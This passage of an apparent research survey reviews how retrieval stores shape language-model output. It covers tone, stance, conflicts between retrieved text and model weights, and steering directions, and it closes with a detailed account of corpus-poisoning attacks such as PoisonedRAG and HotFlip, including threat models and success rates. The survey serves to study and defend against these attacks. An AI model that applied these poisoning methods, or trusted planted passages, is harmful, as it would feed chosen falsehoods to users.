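The stricter check matters because a passage can mention Hungary without saying where the ministers met. TriviaQA was the hardest dataset to clean, since its passages came from a search system and nobody had marked which ones answered the question. The controllability test used TriviaQA questions, yet the models that had never trained on that dataset did best. So a developer can accidentally reduce controllability by training on retrieved passages that don't support the answers paired with them.

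Li and colleagues published these findings in 2022, and newer models may behave differently when a passage conflicts with their weights. KAFT's order of priority also ignores who wrote a passage. Training a model to accept "Russia" teaches it to let any relevant passage override its weights, whether the passage is a correction or a lie. Li and colleagues suggest extending the order to several sources, with trusted ones above the weights and the others below, but they didn't test this.

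### Does a store change tone?

If the store also controls how a model writes, an operator could make it more polite by replacing the text it retrieves. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt RETRO at NVIDIA, tested this with toxic language. They took 10,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection in which some of the openings are themselves toxic. For each one, a RETRO with 1.5 billion weights and a matching GPT model without a store wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective, an automatic rating service, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more:

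| Model and store | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no store | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO, store of its training text | 39–40% | 76–77% | 29–30% |
| RETRO, store of Wikipedia | 35% | 71–73% | 25–26% |

Changing RETRO's store moved the overall figure by four or five points. This effect is probably real, because with this many prompts the standard error of each overall figure is about half a point. But it is much smaller than the gap between toxic and non-toxic prompts, which was more than 40 points for every model.

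One reason for the small effect is that the stores differed little in toxicity. The passages RETRO retrieved from its training text had an average toxicity of 0.177, and those from Wikipedia 0.132. RETRO's continuations averaged 0.146 when it retrieved from its training text. Wang and colleagues did not try a store of abusive text or one of courteous text, either of which might have had a larger effect.

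The ranges in the table include versions that retrieved two, five or ten passages and kept the two least toxic. This filtering made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that passages further down the list resemble the prompt less, so RETRO's attention gives them little weight. If so, choosing passages for their tone means using less relevant ones, which have less influence on the output.

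RETRO also seems to benefit mostly from finding the same words in a retrieved passage. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) found that the number of words a passage shared with the text predicted the drop in perplexity considerably better than similarity of meaning did. Norlund and colleagues likewise found a net benefit even from very short overlaps. A passage can easily supply a name or a date for the next sentence, but tone depends on word choices throughout a text, and a calm encyclopedia article shares few words with a rant.

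### Two opposing stores

A store can change tone much more when its entries are examples of the tone itself. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, built two kNN-LM stores from online comments that human annotators had rated. The toxic store contained comments that at least half the annotators called toxic, and the non-toxic store contained comments that none of them did. At every token, the system searches both stores and computes a next-word distribution from each, p₋ from the toxic store and p₊ from the non-toxic one. It combines them with the model's own distribution:

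p(word) ∝ p_LM(word) × ( p₊(word) / p₋(word) )^α.

The constant α sets how strongly the stores affect the output. Suppose the model gives "mistaken" and "stupid" a probability of 0.10 each. If both stores give "mistaken" 0.10, the ratio of its non-toxic to its toxic probability is 1, and the word keeps its weight. If "stupid" gets 0.02 from the non-toxic store and 0.20 from the toxic one, the ratio is 0.1, and with α at 1 the word keeps only a tenth of its weight. Words equally common in both stores keep their weight, so the stores mainly affect the words that distinguish the two tones.

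Pozzobon and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the same collection that Wang and colleagues used, again with 25 continuations each. Their method reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 25% to 4%. On non-toxic prompts, RETRO's Wikipedia store lowered the figure only from 27% to 25–26%. Differences between the models, and possibly between versions of the rating service, could hardly explain such a large gap. GPT-2 Large's text became slightly less fluent, with its perplexity, as measured by a larger model, rising from 24.7 to 27.1. Increasing α reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity. The method reduced toxicity in models from three families, the largest with 6.9 billion weights.

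Toxicity fell even with a toxic store of only 10,000 tokens, though the output was less varied with fewer than about 500,000. When people start using a new kind of insult, an operator can add examples to the toxic store without retraining the model. But the formula works equally well in reverse, so anyone who could swap the two stores would make toxic words more likely, also without retraining.

### One-sided documents shift a model's stance

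Stance, the side an answer takes on a contested question, changes much more easily than RETRO's tone did. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. They added accurate documents that argued for only one side to a store that already held arguments from both. Two annotators checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252.

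In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the top five retrieved documents. Another model rated every answer as in favor (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the table shows the average rating. The first column gives the share of a topic's debate documents that Yang and colleagues had added, averaged over the topics.

| Share of added documents | Store with added arguments in favor | Store with added arguments against |
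|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Comparing the two stores removes the effect of any lean the model already has. At the highest share, the average ratings differ by about 0.7. Switching an answer from against to in favor changes its rating by 2, so this gap is equivalent to 35% of the answers switching sides. Four other current models also moved in the direction of the added documents, with gaps from 0.41 for Gemma-4-31B to 0.81 for Llama-4-Maverick.

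The 18.9% share meant seven added documents per topic, and the model received only five documents per question, so the added ones could fill every place if the search ranked them highly. The prompt also included an instruction to answer only from the retrieved documents, so a one-sided answer was partly the result of the model following that instruction.

Balancing the documents given to the model had more effect than warning it about bias. Yang and colleagues kept the stores with the highest share of added documents but had a program select two documents in favor, two against and one neutral. The average fell from +0.373 to +0.153 with the first store and rose from −0.325 to +0.038 with the second. When they left the selection alone and instead told the model to weigh both sides equally, the averages were +0.256 and −0.291.

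This kind of control is probably similar to control over facts. The model can report an argument just as it can report a fact, and if all five documents make the same case, an accurate summary of them will be one-sided. The experiment doesn't show that the model would still argue for that side after the documents were removed.

*Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) examines whether retrieval has a broader effect on how answers frame a subject. The store held research articles about COVID-19 treatments, some promoting discredited drugs such as hydroxychloroquine. The researchers used word patterns to identify six types of discourse in the articles. Four older models then answered questions with and without texts of the matching type. Retrieval raised the average similarity between the answers and the texts from about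 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 means identical.

That is a modest rise, and similarity is an ambiguous measure because an answer can come closer to a text by adopting its position or just by reusing its vocabulary. Salari and colleagues report that adding a description of the discourse to the prompt strengthened the alignment, but the similarity of the answers with retrieval rose only to about 0.84. The prompt had a clearer effect in one pair of answers without retrieval. Under an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin as a treatment. When the prompt described the discourse that promotes such drugs and told the model to reflect it, the model called the combination potentially effective.

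### Stored experience changes what agents do

An agent's store can also hold procedures. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this experiential memory. It consists of records of past attempts and strategies drawn from them, and it lets an agent adapt without changes to its weights. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) gives the example of an agent that had to buy Apple shares. Without stored experience, the agent made up the current price and the purchase failed. With advice retrieved from earlier tasks, it looked up the live price first and completed the order. This is a single case, but the stored advice changed the agent's sequence of actions as well as its answer.

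Agents seem to follow such records most closely when the new task resembles an old one. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved records, and how similar the agent's output was to the outputs in those records. These two similarities were strongly correlated, including for agents running on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Some correlation would appear without memory, since similar tasks call for similar actions. But the agents also repeated the mistakes in their records, so storing every attempt without checking it worsened their performance over time.

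A record that was correct when the agent saved it can also become wrong. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks that they could complete only with earlier experience. This experience came in four forms: the earlier conversation, a file of notes, the three most relevant entries from those notes, or a reusable script with the notes. Valid experience in any of these forms made the tasks possible, but out-of-date experience helped much less. The agents still carried over the content of the earlier task, such as the right participants, in 95–100% of runs. Agents relied more on their experience with a tool the more often they had used it.

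## Which source the model follows when memory and weights disagree

An operator who corrects a memory entry needs to know how often the model will give the new answer while its weights still hold the old one. Published estimates range from rarely to almost always. Much of that spread comes from how researchers wrote the false passage, what else they put in the prompt, and what they told the model to do with the passage.

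### Kinds of conflict

A conflict occurs when a retrieved entry and the weights support different answers. If the store places a company's head office in Lyon and the weights favor Paris, the model can't give both. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, distinguish this from two related problems. Entries can contradict each other, as when a search returns both an old press release and a new one. The weights can also be inconsistent, so that the model answers "Paris" to one wording of a question and "Lyon" to another with no entry involved.

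The three often occur together. When two entries disagree, one usually matches the weights, so the weights may determine which entry the model follows. If a model's answer without memory depends on the wording of the question, it is hard to say what its weights hold.

### The entity-substitution test

The standard test comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They paired questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers with passages containing those answers, then used a program to replace every mention of the answer with another of the same type. For example, the program changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

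Their main measure is the memorisation ratio. If p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute, then

memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not.

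The ratio has two weaknesses. It leaves out answers that match neither source, and there were many of these, since the T5 model rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It also can't show whether the weights held the original answer. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when given the unedited passage, so the model may have taken the answer from the passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that a very low ratio may mean that the weights never held the original answer, rather than that the passage overrode it.

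Crude substitution probably also understates how readily models follow an entry, because the edited passage still contains clues to the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Given this sentence, ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the capital. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) made the swaps more realistic by taking substitutes from datasets that list alternative answers to the same questions, but the rest of the passage can still reveal the edit.

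### Coherent passages and mixed evidence

Xie and colleagues used passages written from scratch instead of edited ones. They asked each model a question without any passage and recorded its answer and a short explanation. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer when given its own explanation, so that only stable answers remained.

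They then varied the number of passages on each side. The table gives the memorisation ratio on PopQA questions, where the "original" answer is whatever the model had said unaided, right or wrong:

| Passages for the model's own answer | Passages for the other answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
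| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

With only opposing passages, the models nearly always gave up their own answers. Xie and colleagues describe the rest of the pattern as confirmation bias, which overstates the results. With one passage on each side, a model that weighed them equally would also score 50%, and ChatGPT scored less than that. Better evidence is that GPT-4 kept its own answer half the time when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one, and that all eight models in the study scored above 50% with two passages on each side. Even there, some passages came from Wikipedia and others from ChatGPT, so the sides may not have been equally convincing.

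The order of the passages also mattered for Llama-2-7B. Given one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it, the model kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. Order made little difference for GPT-4, which kept its answer 61% and 63% of the time.

### What decides the outcome

How strongly the weights hold a fact matters most once the model has already stated its answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, sorted into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In one version, the prompt consisted of a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then the question. In the other, the model's own answer stood earlier in the conversation, and the false sentence arrived afterwards as a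 new source that disagreed. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After the model's own answer, obscure | After the model's own answer, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |
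| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |

Most retrieval systems supply passages before the model starts answering, so the first two columns are closer to normal use. But those columns overstate how much knowledge the false sentence overrode. Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of these questions correctly, so the sentence often replaced a wrong guess. DeepSeek's low figures in the last two columns also reflect replies that gave neither answer, about a quarter of the total.

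Models are more likely to follow a false entry when it is plausible, but the entry doesn't need much supporting detail. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating it, using 31 open models. The passage raised the share of answers that followed the claim in every model, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. Some of this increase may come from the added length. In one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share from 29% to 93%. In many models from other families, the same paragraph lowered the share by as much as 39 points.

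Models are less likely to accept absurd claims. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, the memorisation ratio on familiar questions was at least 83%. Llama 4 Maverick likewise rejected a sentence that credited *Breaking Bad*, first broadcast in 2008, to a director who died in 1954. But four of the five models nearly always accepted Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, even though they came with no supporting detail. These sentences may have worked so much better than Longpre and colleagues' edited passages because they contained no leftover clues to the true answer.

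A model is more likely to give an answer when more memory entries support it, as Xie and colleagues' table shows, even if the extra entries add no information. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the false sentence once, Pythia models of every size favored the false answer 85–97% of the time. Jeripity Venkata reports that *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* found memorisation below 3.6% when a model received 50 to 100 passages.

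An entry's stated authority can matter as much as its content. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim fixed and changed only how the prompt presented it. Qwen2.5-7B followed claims worded like "The grass is definitely purple" about 90% of the time, but followed those worded like "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple" only 14% of the time. On questions about what objects are made of, the figures were 58% and 2%. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made a difference of only about one point. On questions about states and countries, the gap between high and low authority was 45–49 points, but adding a few redundant sentences to the prompt cut it to 7–12. None of these cues is evidence of authority, because anyone who writes an entry can include them.

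The instruction had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. On 100 of the questions, with the same false sentences, all five models followed the document essentially every time when told to answer only from it. When the models were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. So Gemini could keep its own answer when told to, although it had almost never done so before.

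Wording that isn't an instruction can matter just as much. After a sentence naming a false capital, Qwen3-14B never favored the true one when the prompt continued in question-and-answer form, but favored it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Fouilhé and colleagues gave their models raw text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so wording may affect deployed assistants less. Still, testing a single template can't establish how much a model relies on its memory.

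### When the model may answer only from the passages

Many retrieval systems tell the model to use nothing but the retrieved text, in the hope of preventing invented answers. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured what this costs on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. The prompt supplied three passages and told the model to reply "Not enough information" if they didn't contain the answer. Each condition had 147 runs:

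| What the model received | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages, and permission to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true passages on other subjects | 0% | 100% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions without passages. Ordinary retrieval failures had the same effect on a smaller scale. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

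The model lost these answers because it followed the prompt's instruction. An operator may accept that loss for questions about private records, where the weights contain nothing useful. Fasolino's questions were about famous subjects, which made retrieval look less useful than it would be for private records. The 147 runs also came from only 37 distinct questions, and the condition without passages had to use a different instruction. These limits make the six-point advantage over retrieved passages uncertain, but not the contrast between 84% and 0%.

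Other models respond differently to irrelevant text. In Xie and colleagues' multiple-choice test, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72–84% of the time when it received only irrelevant passages, while Llama-2-7B chose an answer suggested by those passages more than 92% of the time. KAFT trains a model to return to the answer it gives without any passages, but neither of these models did so often.

### Outdated documents that override correct answers

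An outdated document can mislead a model even if it was accurate when written. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, and American courts deferred to agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. The study counted an answer as an error only if adding the document changed it from right to wrong.

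An outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when it appeared under a neutral heading that gave its year, with no instruction to trust it. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These rates come from only about 50 questions per model, but the direction of the effect is clear because the instruction produced 19 new errors in each model and corrected none. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the study, lost 74 of the 83 medical answers it had right unaided.

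The models' readiness to follow documents also made retrieval useful, since they followed matching up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. But they lacked a way to tell up-to-date documents from outdated ones, and the date alone did little to help. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 cases with a known changeover date. They showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the document was valid in one prompt and outdated in the other. The models' answers changed only modestly.

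When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when this information appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a small table. Smaller models improved less. So an operator who stores only publication dates omits the information that large models use best. That information is often hard to supply, because an old document was written before the decision that replaced it, and someone has to go back and mark the entry.

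Ranking newer documents higher in the search reduces these errors somewhat. With one current and two outdated documents to choose from, a ranking that combined relevance with recency reduced them by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

### Do larger models still ignore the context?

Longpre and colleagues found that the memorisation ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. The KAFT experiments showed a similar trend in still larger models. In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues checked this on 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. They found a rank correlation of +0.53 between model size and the share of memorised answers, where +1 would mean that every larger model gave a larger share of memorised answers than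 every smaller one.

The pattern varies widely between model families. The average correlation was +0.85 for Qwen3 models before instruction training, but −0.56 for Pythia models on questions about company headquarters. Later training can also outweigh size. It lowered the share of memorised answers by about 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by about 21 in Ministral's instruction-following models.

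As with KAFT, part of the effect probably arises because larger models know more. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't say who wrote any of the books in the test. The correlation with size was about +0.8 for books, companies and athletes, but under +0.5 for capitals and official languages, which all but the smallest models know well. Ahmed and colleagues removed this difference by counting only questions that a model can answer unaided, and found no systematic effect of size between about 7 billion and about 70 billion weights.

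The older finding therefore still holds as a tendency among open models that read a short false claim, but it does not predict well how current commercial models behave. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence 98–99% of the time, and both stopped doing so when told to.

### What happens inside the network

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of the network that determines which source a model follows. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of prompts that shared a question and a false passage. One prompt instructed the model to ignore the passage, and the other instructed it to use only the passage. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both prompts correctly.

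They then copied parts of the model's calculation from one prompt of a pair to the other. Copying the attention outputs for the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer appeared later, around layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers encode the choice of source and later layers fetch the answer.

To isolate that choice, Minder and colleagues searched for a single direction in the vector h that layer 16 produces for the last token. A direction is a vector u of length 1, and the component of h along it is one number, u·h. With the model's weights frozen, they adjusted u until swapping this one number between the two prompts also swapped the answers. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and set the number by hand:

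h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u,

with c at 6 to follow the passage and −6 to follow the weights. This got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% for the same model with written instructions. The same direction worked on the original chat model without the extra training, at 73%. It also worked on the base model, but only with worked examples in the prompt. Gemma and Mistral models each had a similar direction of their own. Control was weaker when the model had to reason from the passage than when it could copy the answer.

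Earlier researchers had tried to trace the model's choice of source to attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. They sorted influential heads into "context heads", which supposedly promote the passage's answer, and "memory heads", which supposedly promote the answer stored in the weights. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that some heads switch roles depending on the passage. They switched off heads in Gemma-2B one at a time and ranked them by how much this raised the probability of the passage's answer when the passage was a one-sentence false claim. When the passage was longer and coherent, switching off two of the top four heads lowered that probability instead. For one of these two, the effect changed from a 13-point rise with the short passage to a 17-point fall with the longer one.

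The effects of switching off individual heads didn't add up either. With coherent false passages, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head changes the input to later heads, and so their output.

A single attention head can push the model toward both the context and the knowledge stored in its weights, with the balance depending on the head's input. Li, Chen and Tong call this the superposition of context and memory. Their steering method, JuICE, addresses it by selecting a few heads whose effect points the same way across different kinds of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. Because the first run is undisturbed, intervening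 on one head can't distort the output recorded from another.

### Steering a model and explaining its choice

Steering a model strongly along a direction may change its answers even if the model makes little use of that direction in ordinary runs. Minder and colleagues have some evidence beyond steering, since model versions that separated the two instructions more clearly along their direction also did better at the task (a correlation of 0.91). But they found the direction by training on explicit instructions, so it's unclear whether the model also uses it to settle conflicts when the prompt expresses no preference.

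Shih and colleagues tested natural use more directly. They first averaged the model's vectors over high-authority and low-authority prompts in which the passage agreed with the weights, and took the difference as the authority direction s. Estimating it without any conflict meant that it couldn't simply encode which source had won. They then took matched prompts with a false claim and exchanged only the component along s. If z_H and z_L are its values in the high- and low-authority runs, the low-authority vector becomes

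h_L′ = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s.

They repeated the exchange at eight layers, in both directions. The inserted values all came from ordinary runs, so the test measures how much of the authority effect passes through this component at the strengths that occur in such runs.

Shih and colleagues report that the exchange closed 68% of the authority gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions closed almost none. These figures sum the effects of the two swaps, so a complete exchange of behavior would score 200%. On average, a single swap closed 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. Adding four times the average difference at one layer of Qwen raised the rate of following low-authority claims from 14% to 76%. The direction therefore affects the model's choice, but by less than steering suggests. The evidence is weaker for Llama and OLMo, because the strictest control directions had effects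 closer to those of the authority direction.

The directions transferred poorly between subjects. On questions about materials, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from questions about colors closed 9%. With states and countries, a direction learned on one set distinguished high-authority prompts from low-authority ones in the other almost perfectly, but exchanging values along it at any single layer barely changed the answers. Shih and colleagues did not try exchanging values at several layers at once in that setting, so doing so might still change the answers.

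## Planted passages: what false text must do to change an answer

A model that follows its memory will also follow false entries planted by unauthorized people. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes three groups who could plant them. Wikipedia editors can alter a store built from the site, and earlier research conservatively estimated that 6.5% of its articles were open to malicious editing. Website owners can publish pages for a search assistant to find. Insiders can add text to a company's private store.

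The planter picks a target question and the answer they want the model to give. If the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the planted answer might be "Tim Cook". Questions about which product to buy or whether a company is close to bankruptcy would be more profitable targets. The planter can add text but can't change the model's weights, the retriever or the user's question.

Zou and colleagues also assume that the planter can neither read the store nor query the model. In one version of their threat model the planter has the retriever's weights, and in the other the planter knows nothing about the retriever. Having the weights is realistic because many systems use retrievers that anyone can download. Both versions make the more demanding assumption that the planter knows how the user will word the question.

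### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then give the planted answer (the generation condition). For a single passage, and an answer the model would not have given anyway,

attack success rate = P(retrieved) × P(model gives the planted answer | retrieved).

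If the search returns the passage for 90% of target questions and the model follows it in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of target questions. The success rate can't exceed the lower of the two rates, so a passage that the search returns for only 10% of target questions can't change more than 10% of the answers, however convincing it is.

Zou and colleagues compared several kinds of planted text on Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question and five places in the prompt:

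| Planted text | Planted passages retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the question but gives no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Nonsense tuned to sway a model, ignoring the search | 0% | 2% |
| States the false answer, with no attempt to suit the search | 48% | 69% |
| Written to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, passages of the third kind did as well as any other. The search returned 99% of them, and the model gave the planted answer every time. So for some questions, a plain false statement on the right subject meets both conditions without any attempt to influence the search.

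The main experiment tested eight models, including GPT-4, the strongest, on 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the attack succeeded on 88–97% of questions from Natural Questions, 93–99% from HotpotQA and 89–96% from MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. Attackers who had the retriever's weights did not consistently do better.

Some features of the design raised these figures. Without planted text, the system answered only 70–83% of the questions correctly, so some of the planted answers counted as successes replaced answers that were already wrong. The researchers told the model to answer from the retrieved text, the same instruction that made current models follow a false document almost every time in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. The scoring program also counted any output containing the planted answer, even if the model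 went on to reject it. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

An operator would have trouble noticing such an attack from the system's general performance. Zou and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 other questions with the planted passages in the store. The search returned a planted passage for 0.3% of these questions, and none of the answers changed.

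### Five passages among millions

The share of the store that is planted hardly affects the outcome. A passage's score depends only on the passage and the question. If the system retrieves k passages, a planted one gets in by outscoring the k-th best genuine passage, and adding millions of passages on other subjects does not change that threshold. When Zou and colleagues repeated their Natural Questions test with a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages instead of 2.7 million, the attack's success rate went from 97% to 95%. Five planted passages make up about 0.00002% of the larger store but can fill all five places in the prompt.

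The planted share of the retrieved set matters much more. Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five that the model received:

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With several planted passages, the product becomes a sum. If P(j) is the probability that j of them reach the prompt and f(j) is the success rate in the table, then

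attack success rate = the sum over j of P(j) × f(j).

Suppose one planted passage reaches the prompt 90% of the time. On Natural Questions, a single planted passage in the prompt changes the answer 48% of the time, so it succeeds on 0.9 × 0.48 = 43% of questions. If the planter adds four more passages and all five reach the prompt together 90% of the time, success rises to 90%. The retrieval rate is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from removing the genuine passages that would have contradicted the planted one.

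In one of the failures, the search returned a genuine passage along with the planted text. The question was who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", and the planted answer was John Newton. The genuine passage credited William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 gave his name.

However, planted passages often compete with only a few genuine passages that support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the top five passages retrieved for each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using a store with no planted text. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer.

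Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured this displacement in two small document collections, one scientific and one medical, without generating any answers. In the scientific collection, a single planted document per question reached the top ten every time when the search combined word matching with a simple measure of meaning. As planted documents pushed out evidence, the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% in the clean collection to 65% with one planted document per question and 55% with five.

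### How much the planter must know about the question

Someone planting false passages may have to guess how users will word their questions, but this protects users only a little. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the target questions after the passages were in place, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

Sung and colleagues varied how much of the question the planter knew. On 162 long questions, a planter who knew two randomly chosen keywords, about a fifth of the total, got a document into the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four keywords, this rose to 89.5%. They excluded short questions because two keywords can make up nearly all of one.

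The attack succeeded less often against an agent that runs its own searches, working on 52–72% of questions in Zou and colleagues' tests. The agent writes its own queries and may search several times, so its queries probably differ more from the target question.

Other attackers plant passages without targeting a particular question. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), two of whom also worked on TRIME, studied this case in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They call the attack corpus poisoning, a term that others now use for planted passages in general. They used the retriever's weights and a set of sample questions to produce passages that scored highly against many questions at once, then tested the passages on new questions. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

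Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, later reran the code. The table gives both sets of results on Natural Questions:

| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
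| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0% | 0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

Most of the figures agree, but those for the further-trained Contriever differ widely, and Li and colleagues suspect a misprint in the original. Zhong and colleagues planted 500 passages, under 0.02% of the store, and every retriever in the table returned a planted passage for at least half of the test questions.

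The choice of retriever clearly matters, and vector length seems to be part of the reason. An inner product grows with the vectors' length as well as their similarity in direction, so a passage with a very long vector can score well against almost any question. Li and colleagues found that passages planted against Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. For Dragon+, a newer retriever that resisted the attack better, the averages were 70.87 for planted passages and 65.65 for ordinary ones. If this explanation is right, comparing only the direction of vectors should stop attacks that rely on length, but it would not stop passages that truly resemble the question. Zou and colleagues' attack worked equally well with either way of comparing vectors.

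The attack has two practical weaknesses. Passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, and most read as strings of unrelated words. They also rarely meet the generation condition. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, the search nearly always returned passages of this kind, but they produced the planted answer for 1–3% of questions. They can still crowd out genuine text, and an attacker can include a message in them. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed piece of misinformation, ten passages put it in the top 20 results for 59.6% of questions.

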